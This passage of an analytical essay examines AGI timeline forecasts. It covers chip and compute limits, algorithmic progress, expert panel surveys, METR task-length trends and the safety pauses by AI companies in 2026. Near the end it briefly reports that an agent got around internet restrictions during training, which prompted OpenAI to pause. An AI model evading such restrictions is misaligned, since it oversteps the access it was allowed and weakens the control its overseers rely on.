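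Chips are a stronger reason to expect a limit around 2030. Todd estimates that AI chips already use around half of the most advanced production capacity, so taking capacity from other products could double AI chip production only about once more. Epoch AI's figure of 12% for 2025 covers a wider range of advanced chip production and would leave room for three doublings. After that, growth depends on new factories and on ASML's lithography machines. Todd thinks ASML might only be able to support 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with a recent rate of three- to fivefold a year.

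### Whether limits mean a large slowdown

We can test Todd's last step using his own growth rates. He estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, so what he calls effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. The table shows how long a 144-fold rise would take if growth slowed.

| Growth in computing power per year | Improvement in algorithms per year | Time for a 144-fold rise |
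|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 4.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 6.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 8-fold | 2 years |

These results fit Todd's estimates that two years of progress would take three to five years if growth slowed only in computing, and five to seven if it also slowed in the research workforce.

The last row shows how much AI would have to contribute to prevent a slowdown. Algorithms would have to improve eightfold a year instead of threefold, or about 1.9 times as fast (ln 8 / ln 3). METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the whole industry could achieve a similar gain in algorithms alone, it would make up for the slower growth in computing power. But METR measured the performance of finished models, not algorithms alone. Researchers also need computing power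 to find better algorithms, so the gain might shrink as growth in computing power slows.

There are possible outcomes between AGI by 2030 and a slowdown. AI could do enough research to partly offset the limits that would cause a slowdown, without being able to do all of the research. High revenue could also ease those limits. Todd points out that TSMC has invested only $150 billion in five years, and that AI companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for electricity.

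Todd allows for such mixed cases. If there is no major pause, he gives about a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives a 30% chance to a medium scenario, in which progress starts to slow but AI can still automate coding in the early 2030s, and AGI might follow one year later or three to ten years later. The remaining 30% covers other outcomes, including decades in which AI automates a lot of well-defined work but life otherwise looks fairly normal. He adds that his estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

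### What forecasting models do with researcher numbers

Todd also claims that the annual chance of AGI will fall substantially if it has not arrived by 2028–2032. We can examine this with the version of Davidson's method that counts each 1% rise in accumulated researcher-years as a trial. Suppose the workforce grows by 20% a year for a long time, and then its growth slows.

| Workforce growth after the slowdown | Trials per year at the slowdown | After 5 years | After 10 years |
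|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5% a year | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| None | 18 | 10 | 6 |

Even if hiring only replaced people who left, the number of trials would take more than five years to halve, because everyone already in the field would keep working. But if each trial is a 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run, the number drops almost immediately from 110 a year to 41 when growth slows from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. Todd's claim therefore depends more on growth in computing power than on hiring.

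The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to become much more important than hiring. According to Todd's summary of its work, AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and if the trend continues, they would be 20 times as productive in 2028, a tenfold rise in about two years. Over two years, a workforce growing by 23% a year becomes only 1.5 times as large, and one growing as fast as OpenAI's becomes 3.9 times as large.

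In a forecast like this, the assumed growth in human researchers matters less than the assumed uplift from AI. If the uplift stayed at two, hiring would again be the main source of added research effort. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold gain in coding alone would speed up research by much less than 20-fold.

AI Futures expects AI to become able to automate coding between about 2027 and 2030, and to become better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later, between about 2028 and 2033.

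### Why the expert panel gives later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. These dates are roughly 15 to 20 years later than those from AI Futures.

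Different definitions explain some of the gap. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. AI Futures requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks. Surveys by AI Impacts show how much wording can matter. In the December 2024 round, the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation were 56 years apart, although a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while the answers of those asked for a probability for a given year implied 34 years.

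Some of the institute's other questions ask panel members to predict what their colleagues will say. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute reworded one such result. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain of moderately fast progress might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

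But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the panel also expects slower progress on a test with a fixed definition. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

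By September 2026, the best models could do three-hour tasks at that level of reliability, according to 80,000 Hours. Reaching eight hours requires another 1.4 doublings in task length. That would take until early 2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or until mid-2027 at the older pace of one every seven months. The experts' date now looks too late unless progress slows sharply.

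Forecasters also seem to disagree about how much harder professional work is to automate than the tasks METR uses. The superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour tasks in 2028 but AGI only in 2047, so they must think much professional work is far harder. Todd considers this one of the strongest arguments against AGI by 2030, because AI companies can't easily train models on vague, long-running work with no clear measure of success.

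### Forecasts at full speed

Many of these forecasts are conditional. Todd's probabilities apply "absent a major pause", and AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Events in 2026 showed that AI companies don't always develop systems as fast as they can.

Besides its two-week pause in August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

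On 12 September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman said he agreed. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* quotes Bloomberg Economics analyst Michael Deng, who considers safety an increasingly direct constraint on developing the most advanced models. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40% of researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted slower development and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

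The pauses have not clearly reversed the acceleration. METR found the twofold speedup at Anthropic after the pauses had begun, but its measurement covered a whole year, so a few weeks of restrictions would barely have affected it.

A two-week pause hardly changes a long-range forecast. It takes up about 4% of a year, and researchers can often do other useful work in the meantime, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. Repeated pauses would matter more. If they reduced companies' annual progress by a quarter, a milestone four years away at full speed would take 5.3 years.

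The effect of a pause also depends on how many companies stop. If the leading company pauses for a year while a rival six months behind keeps going at the same speed, the pause delays the first AGI by only six months. This is why Amodei wants companies to coordinate. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.
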